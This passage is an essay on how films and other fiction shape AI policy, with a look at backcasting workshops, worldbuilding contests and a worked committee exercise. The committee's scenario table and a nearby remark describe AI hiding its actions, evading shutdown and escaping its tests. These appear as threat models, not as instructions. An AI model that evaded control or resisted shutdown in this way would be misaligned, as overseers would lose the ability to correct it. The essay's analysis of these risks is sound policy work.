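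The image of the teenage hacker may also have misled people about who posed the most danger. At the time, dishonest or disgruntled employees who already had access to a computer were a far greater risk than outsiders breaking in. A film about a resentful employee would have been more accurate, but Reagan probably wouldn't have brought it up in an arms control meeting.

### *Mission: Impossible* and President Biden's order

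Before President Biden signed a long executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) at Camp David. In the film, governments compete to control the Entity, a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched the film with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*, Associated Press).

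Reed didn't say the film led to the order, but two days later Fortune (2023) reported that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" it. WFMK, a Michigan radio station, called the order "partially inspired" by the film and added that Biden's fears had grown after he saw it. The claim about his fears is a fair reading of Reed's remark, but the claim that the film helped inspire the order goes well beyond it.

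By the time *Dead Reckoning* came out in July, the White House was already working on AI policy. Biden had met civil society groups in San Francisco in June and told them to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the drafting, including two cabinet meetings and two meetings of his science advisers. The order also built on safety commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing for action on discrimination, the European Union was finishing its AI law, and Britain was about to hold a summit on AI safety. *WarGames* had raised a question that apparently no president had asked before, whereas nearly everyone in government was already asking about AI when *Dead Reckoning* came out.

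The order's contents don't suggest that the film had much influence on the choice of measures either. The order required developers of the most advanced systems to share their safety test results with the government, and it covered privacy, civil rights and workers. It did list evading human control among the dangers of the most powerful models, which resembles the Entity, but researchers had been warning about that for years. Biden also wanted AI-generated material labeled. Boak and O'Brien trace this to his worry about fake images and sounds, after he had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog and heard how a few seconds of a voice could be turned into a whole fake conversation. On this evidence, the pictures are more likely than the Tom Cruise film to have shaped the order.

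When President Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI, he couldn't have taken an ending from *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, because the film stops with the Entity, its rogue AI, still at large. The heroes didn't trap it until the 2025 sequel, which came out after President Trump had revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Reed's remark still suggests that the film gave Biden, who was already worried, one more vivid example, much as *AI 2027* may have done for Vice President Vance. Even Biden might not know whether the example made him any more determined.

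### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Charli Carpenter's survey with Kevin Young found that the phrase "killer robots" made almost no difference to public opposition to autonomous weapons. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she also interviewed leading campaigners for a ban and observed key events of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She had already described much of what she saw in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), published in Good Authority.

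In her account, science fiction at first kept the subject off the agenda. By 2007, journalists were using *The Terminator* and the television series *Battlestar Galactica* to illustrate stories about military robots. In 2009, a group of scientists and philosophers formed a committee to warn about them and asked established disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of exploiting fears from Hollywood. The organisations didn't start a campaign until April 2013.

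Organisations like these have limited money and turn down many causes, so the hype may not have been the only reason. But the case contradicts the usual assumption that frightening films make it easier to campaign against machines. Serious people may avoid being associated with a subject because it is so familiar from fiction.

The campaigners then chose a name that embraced the connection to science fiction. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament campaigns, explained the choice with a lesson from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He thought that mentioning science fiction at the start let campaigners move on to the real world. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In reports and meetings with governments, they discussed "fully autonomous weapons", "meaningful human control", and whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian,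 as the laws of war require.

Carpenter was in Geneva in May 2014, when delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations. She reports that no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* during the formal discussion. The speakers who did refer to science fiction opposed the campaign. Nils Melzer, a legal expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised an objective view instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Newspapers were less restrained than the campaigners, and the Wall Street Journal announced "Judgment Day for Killer Robots".

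Carpenter was answering critics who accused the campaign of scaremongering, and she may have drawn the contrast a little too sharply. She points out that editors, not authors, usually choose the headlines and pictures for opinion pieces. Yet her bibliography lists a 2014 piece on the campaign's website by its coordinator, Mary Wareham, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Another by Wareham, for Human Rights Watch, is called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". The campaigners evidently used fiction to get the public's attention but kept it out of their legal arguments.

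The Geneva talks then made little progress for years. In November 2026, governments at the talks decided to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

*The Terminator* supplied the images journalists used and, indirectly, the campaign's name. It would be hard to credit or blame the film for the demand for human control or for the long delay. The demand comes from the laws of war and would make sense to someone who had never seen a film about robots. The delay is easier to explain by the interests of the countries that might build such weapons than by ideas about Skynet.

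### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

Opponents of a measure can use a film as easily as its supporters can. They can call a concern science fiction, which makes anyone who raises it look foolish without showing that the concern is false. Campaigners against autonomous weapons anticipated this. In its earliest statement on the subject, one of their organisations acknowledged that some people might dismiss such robots as science fiction, and answered that armies were already using systems that needed less and less human direction.

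Even a president can face ridicule for bringing up a film. When Reagan described *WarGames* to legislators, some looked around the room with raised eyebrows or hid their smiles. Less than three months earlier, he had called for lasers that could shoot down Soviet missiles. People had widely dismissed the plan as nutty, and its popular name, "Star Wars", came from a film. His administration still spent billions of dollars on it, so ridicule doesn't always make a government drop an idea.

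Films can also make a subject respectable. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work in Hollywood, told MEL Magazine that advisers on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* hoped to reduce the "giggle factor", the tendency to laugh at the idea of an asteroid hitting the Earth. Kirby calls using a film to win support for a cause the "WarGames Effect", and compares it to the ghost in *A Christmas Carol* who shows Scrooge a terrible future that he can still prevent. The comparison depends on the ending, because Scrooge wouldn't have changed his ways if the ghost had told him it was already too late.

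People stopped laughing at hackers and asteroids but still use the Terminator to mock worries about weapons. One possible reason is that the first two threats could be checked. Vessey needed a week to find out that military computers were vulnerable, and astronomers can look for asteroids. Nobody can find out that quickly whether an AI more capable than any today would turn on its makers. Without a quick answer, people may give the association with a film more weight than they should, whether it leads them to dismiss the threat or to fear it.

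For the same reason, how often legislators mention Skynet in debates on AI would be a poor measure of *The Terminator*'s influence. Some may mention it to warn about AI and others to mock those warnings, and all of them may have decided how to vote before they thought of the film.

### Dystopian fiction and radical action

Fiction could also affect policy by changing what citizens are willing to do or accept. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories, which are set in oppressive or ruined societies. The stories made people readier to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it, contrary to the common assumption that bleak stories make audiences give up on politics.

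This is an effect on people's preferences, or at least on what they think is justified in pursuing them. It doesn't show that anyone came to expect a dystopia. People also only said what they thought was justified, and far fewer would ever act on that opinion.

Jones and Paris studied the dystopian genre in general, so applying their finding to AI is a guess. It is a plausible guess because some well-known AI films present sabotage as heroic. In *Terminator 2*, the heroes blow up the offices of the company whose work will lead to Skynet. In *Transcendence*, activists murder an AI researcher, and the government later joins forces with them. If the finding extends to films like these, such films might make attacks on AI companies seem more excusable without making anyone think an AI takeover is more likely.

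Someone who thinks violence is justified doesn't necessarily support regulation. They may have lost patience with legislation, and an attack on a laboratory could make lawmakers less willing to listen to peaceful critics. The experiments don't show which laws the participants would have wanted.

### What each template might favour

Each of the three familiar endings seems to suggest certain laws. This is an inference from the plots, since none of the cases above shows officials choosing a measure because of how a story ends.

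In a rebellion story, the danger is a machine that stops obeying. The obvious remedies are an off-switch, a ban on building such machines, or a rule that keeps them away from weapons. But in some films, trying to switch the machine off can be dangerous. Skynet attacks in *Terminator 2* because its operators try to switch it off. In *WarGames*, a general wants to unplug the computer but learns that this would make the missile silos launch, as if his base had been destroyed. A careful viewer might conclude that an off-switch is worth having only if engineers have made sure beforehand that it is safe to use, which is close to what researchers on the subject think.

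In *I, Robot*, VIKI interprets its instructions too broadly rather than disobeying them, and it can act on that interpretation because it controls every new robot in the city. Stories of benevolent culling therefore suggest limits on the authority delegated to AI. A legislature might forbid an AI to order the use of force, require a person to approve certain decisions, or prevent one system from running several vital services. Such limits would be useful whether the AI had excellent intentions or had none and contained an error.

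Merger stories raise questions about how to regulate human enhancement. One question in *Transcendence* is whether a copy of a person's mind has that person's rights and property, and one in *Ghost in the Shell* is whether an AI can ask for asylum. More practical questions would include who may read the data from a brain implant and whether an employer may require one. These stories could lead to opposite laws, because people who know only the frightening versions might want to ban the technology, while those who find the new being at the end of *Ghost in the Shell* appealing might want to protect their right to use it.

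The three cases offer little evidence that officials follow these suggestions. A film about a computer that nearly starts a nuclear war preceded a directive on telecommunications and computer security. Biden's order, which followed a film about a rogue AI, contained rules on testing and labelling but no ban. The campaign against autonomous weapons took its popular image from a rebellion film, but its main demand is human control over decisions to kill, which would limit the authority delegated to machines. Even a weapon that does exactly what its commander asked can break the laws of war by killing the wrong people.

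Templates might have a greater effect on which measures are never considered. None of the three templates directs attention to a gradual loss of human influence. The remedies for that would offer little drama in a film, and might include keeping people trained in work that machines now do, or checking every few years whether an agency could still manage without its software.

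## How deliberation and research can consider more futures

If familiar stories keep people from considering some futures, one remedy is to ask them to spend a few hours thinking about those futures. Planning groups, campaigners and film producers have tried this. They have produced many imagined futures, but very little evidence that anyone judged AI differently afterwards.

### Backcasting

Backcasting is a planning method in which a group describes a future it wants and then works back to the steps that would lead there. Vicsek and Pinter recommend it as a way to narrow the imagination gap, because participants can't finish the exercise without describing a good future. Their main example is a study that Vicsek co-wrote. Köves, Feher and colleagues (2024), in *Entangled AI*, describe two one-day workshops in Hungary in the summer of 2022. The 16 participants included AI developers, academics,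 a lawyer and a journalist. The work had four stages:

1. Participants spent an hour brainstorming fragments of a good future.
2. For five hours, in small groups that kept changing, they wrote headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into one text, which the participants then revised.
3. For four hours, small groups set goals for 2060 and worked out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025.
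4. The researchers spent another ten hours drawing a map of how the parts of the vision affected one another.

In the resulting vision, AI monitors the environment and helps meet everyone's basic needs. People still direct its development, anyone can inspect the software or refuse to use it, and profit matters less than it does now. People have a chance to be "human beings rather than human doings". Borrowing a term from quantum physics, the researchers called the vision "entangled AI" because in it AI, society and nature depend on one another.

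The third stage is probably the most useful for policy, because it turns a wish into a series of decisions. Suppose a group wants patients in 2060 to be able to refuse AI in their medical care. Hospitals in 2050 would then need doctors who can work without it, so medical schools in 2040 would still have to teach skills that AI had made unnecessary for most purposes. Someone would have to pay for that teaching, and a group that isn't willing to may find that it wants the goal less than it thought.

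The vision is far richer than the robot cleaners that most of the Budapest students described. But the people who produced it were specialists with ten hours to work, while the students had part of an interview that lasted an hour at most. A fair test would give similar specialists ten hours for an ordinary discussion.

Köves and colleagues didn't measure what participants could imagine or what they expected before and after the workshops, and they don't report a satisfaction survey. The closest evidence they offer is that participants noticed, in the closing discussion, that they had talked mostly about society and ethics instead of technology. The researchers credit backcasting with avoiding pessimistic and extreme outcomes, but people asked to describe an ideal future are unlikely to describe a disaster.

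The workshops also had gaps. Human augmentation hardly came up, so a method meant to widen the discussion largely left out merger, one of the three most familiar endings. Nobody mentioned European Union regulation, although all the participants were European. All of them were white and 15 were men, which Köves and colleagues acknowledge as a serious limitation. The group also met a few months before ChatGPT came out, so by its first deadline, 2025, the world was rather different from the one it had planned for.

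### Worldbuilding contests

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful but plausible worlds with advanced AI. Entries had to be set in 2045, in a world where artificial general intelligence has existed for at least five years. The rules also specified that the United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there have been no major wars or global catastrophes.

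Each team had to explain how the world got there in a timeline with at least two events and one statistic for every year from 2022. Teams also wrote two short stories, each about a day in one person's life, answered a set of questions, and made a video, a piece of music or some other artwork. The worlds had to be believable and consistent, but not necessarily the most likely.

The FLI worldbuilding contest drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Scientific American describes one entry in which a central AI distributes goods fairly, and another in which people belong to digital nations without territory. Researchers from two Cambridge centres took second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Jackson Wagner, another contestant, contrasted the "wild sci-fi" of some finalists with the sober, professional optimism of a team experienced in AI governance.

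The rules, however, excluded worlds in which AI had stalled or the great powers had gone to war over it. That makes sense for a contest about reaching a good future, but it also means that the 144 hopeful entries are no more evidence that the future will be good than films about AI rebellions are evidence that AI will rebel.

A 2026 contest starts from almost the opposite premise. GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?* asks writers to suppose that the best AI stopped improving on September 1, 2026, but that by 2040 everyone on Earth has constant access to a system about that good. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI.) The organisers call this future "mundane", and films have mostly ignored it. Writers can make it good or bad, and the prompt's suggestions include tireless tutoring and surveillance.

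The Future of Life Institute reports how many people took part, but not whether taking part changed what they could imagine, expected or wanted. The contestants were volunteers, who were probably already better than most people at inventing futures. The institute could run a proper test fairly cheaply with the free worldbuilding course it has been preparing, by randomly choosing which applicants start first. When the first group finished, both groups would describe as many futures as they could and say how likely each one was. Any sizeable difference between the groups would probably be due to the course.

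### Sets of contrasting scenarios

Governments and research bodies more often publish several futures side by side. They usually pick a few uncertainties, combine different outcomes into consistent stories, and ask how a policy would fare in each. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science used this approach to write five scenarios for AI in 2030. The scenarios varied in how capable and safe AI was, who controlled it, how widely people used it, and how well countries cooperated. In one, advanced AI was hard to control, and in another, AI was a disappointment.

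Some sets of scenarios are narrower. Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* has two scenarios, both meant to be desirable. In one, people rely on controllable and often specialised AI tools. In the other, they speed up technologies that are decentralised, democratic and defensive. These scenarios could help someone choose between two good futures but would do little to prepare them for a bad one.

Psychologists have tested the underlying idea, though not with AI. In experiments that Edward Hirt and Keith Markman published in 1995, some people explained how one outcome of an event might come about, and others explained two different outcomes. Explaining a single outcome biased people towards it, much as imagining a Carter victory did in Carroll's study. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias only if people found that outcome plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first.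 In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported that business students generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through several scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this was probably an improvement.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a less encouraging result with political experts. Working through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada made the experts less attached to one future by making too many futures seem likely. The probabilities they gave to competing outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. The experts who were most open to other points of view inflated their estimates the most.

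The experiments support asking people to explain a second or third plausible outcome, but they don't support presenting a long series of vivid ones. The participants worked through scenarios themselves, so an official who skims a finished report may get much less from it, and could sincerely praise it without changing any estimates.

### Who pays for hopeful stories

Companies that sell AI stand to benefit from hopeful stories about it. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on the Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest for optimistic science fiction films. Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, was tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. He asked "why would you want to live there?" if those are the only images people have of the future.

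Google backed the prize and asked for films about an "optimistic, technology-forward future". The software company Salesforce was the main sponsor, according to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*. The four judges that XPRIZE (2026) announced in August included a Google vice president and the novelist Neal Stephenson, whose *Snow Crash* does not portray technology companies favorably.

The winner, *The Gifted*, beat more than 2,500 other entries, and its maker will get $2.5 million to turn it into a feature film. In the plot summarised by *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), an 11-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in software, and what emerges spreads through the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community". The idea is touching, but it resembles the first act of *I, Robot*, in which one AI connected to everything looks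 after people for their own good. The finished film may well address whether the town agreed to this. If it doesn't, it could make unchecked power seem safe because the AI has a mother's voice.

The organisers also overstate what stories can do. Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, which advertised the award ceremony, argues that the future "almost always arrives first as a story" and mentions the submarine, the video call and the trip to the moon. Those examples all came true, but far more stories about the future did not.

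A sponsor's interest doesn't make a story false, though. The studios behind the Terminator films wanted to make money too, and the Future of Life Institute has a cause to promote. Variety is the better safeguard. Vicsek and Pinter warn that hopeful visions could end up "whitewashing the agendas of technology firms", and they want people with competing interests, including marginalised groups, to have a real say in which futures get attention. A contest could help by taking money from funders who disagree with each other, keeping them off the jury, and asking every entrant to say who would be worse off in the imagined world.

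A sincere utopia can also mislead people. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and people need visions of utopia. But he draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to recommend a pragmatic utopianism that combines hope with humility. An institute at Google DeepMind published the essay, so the same question about sponsors applies, although its advice to be humble is good for the sponsor as well.

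In practice, humility could mean including a good future's drawbacks and conflicts in the story. Scientific American describes a winning script from a scriptwriting contest, set in a town where AI serves everyone equally and a rare murder unsettles the residents. The murder gives the script a plot and leaves room for doubts about the town.

### From "will AI rebel?" to a list of futures

Suppose the chair of a legislative committee wants to open its hearings on AI with the question "Will AI rebel?" The members would probably spend the first morning debating whether a machine can want anything. The clerk suggests a broader question about who or what might be making the important decisions in 2045, and how that might have come about.

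Each member writes down three answers before hearing anyone else's, so that one vivid example doesn't crowd out the rest. Staff combine the duplicates. They then ask engineers, and people whose benefits or job applications already depend on software, what is missing. The committee keeps only the futures that would call for different decisions, which leaves six.

| Situation in 2045 | What it assumes | Early signs |
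|---|---|---|
| AI has escaped human control | Very capable systems have aims their makers didn't intend, and can avoid being shut down | Newer models hide their actions more often than older ones |
| A few people rule through AI | AI obeys, but hardly anyone controls it | Security forces replace staff who could refuse an order |
| People have gradually lost influence | AI mostly obeys, but competition rewards handing decisions to it | Agencies can't function during an outage, and officials rarely overrule the software |
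| Many AIs compete | No developer keeps a long lead | Rivals soon match each new system, and AI agents from different companies cause accidents together |
| AI has stalled but is everywhere | Better systems are too hard or expensive to build | Abilities level off for years while prices fall |
| AI is a dependable tool | Engineers fix failures, and people keep the skill to overrule it | Serious failures become rarer as use grows |

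The first row still contains the chair's question. The rows overlap, since people could lose influence while many AIs compete, so members choose the description that would fit 2045 best. They also add a seventh row for "something else". Their probabilities must total 100 percent, which prevents the inflated sums that Tetlock found. The probabilities could still be wrong, so the committee treats them as a record of its disagreements.

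An early sign is useful only if it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose members think a dependable tool is twice as likely as a gradual loss of influence. An inspector then reports that most benefits offices couldn't process claims during an outage. Members judge this three times as likely if people are losing influence. The odds of losing influence, compared with a dependable tool, change from 1 to 2 into

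(1 ÷ 2) × 3 = 3 ÷ 2

so losing influence is now the likelier of the two. Some alarming events are less informative. The escape of OpenAI's models from their tests in July 2026 fits a future in which AI gets out of control, but also one in which engineers learn from early failures. Whether escapes become rarer over the next few years would tell the committee more.

Next, the members consider what they could do, and in which futures each measure would help.

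| Measure | Where it would help most |
|---|---|
| Make developers report serious incidents | All six |
| Keep enough trained staff to run essential services without AI | Escaped AI, lost influence, competing AIs, stalled AI |
| Require several people to approve any use of force by AI | Escaped AI, rule by a few, competing AIs |
| Pay for research on shutting down systems that resist | Escaped AI |

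Incident reporting is an easy choice because it is useful whichever future arrives. The committee shouldn't simply rank measures by the number of futures in which they help, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained staff would prevent 2 units of harm in futures with a combined probability of 70 percent, and that shutdown research would prevent 50 units in a future with a probability of 5 percent:

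- trained staff: 0.70 × 2 = 1.4
- shutdown research: 0.05 × 50 = 2.5

The research prevents more expected harm even though it helps in only one future. This partly answers the complaint that long lists spread attention over unlikely outcomes. A list lets the committee compare an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance, and drop futures that would change none of its decisions. But the comparison depends on the 5 percent estimate. If the true figure were 1 percent, the trained staff would prevent more expected harm than the research.

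A research funder could use the same list to choose studies that would distinguish between two futures. For example, it could pay for a trial to find out whether people are losing the ability to work without AI. A government agency would switch off its AI software for a day in some randomly chosen offices, and researchers would compare how many claims the staff handled correctly there and in the offices that still had AI. Repeating the trial every year would show whether the staff were getting worse at working without it.
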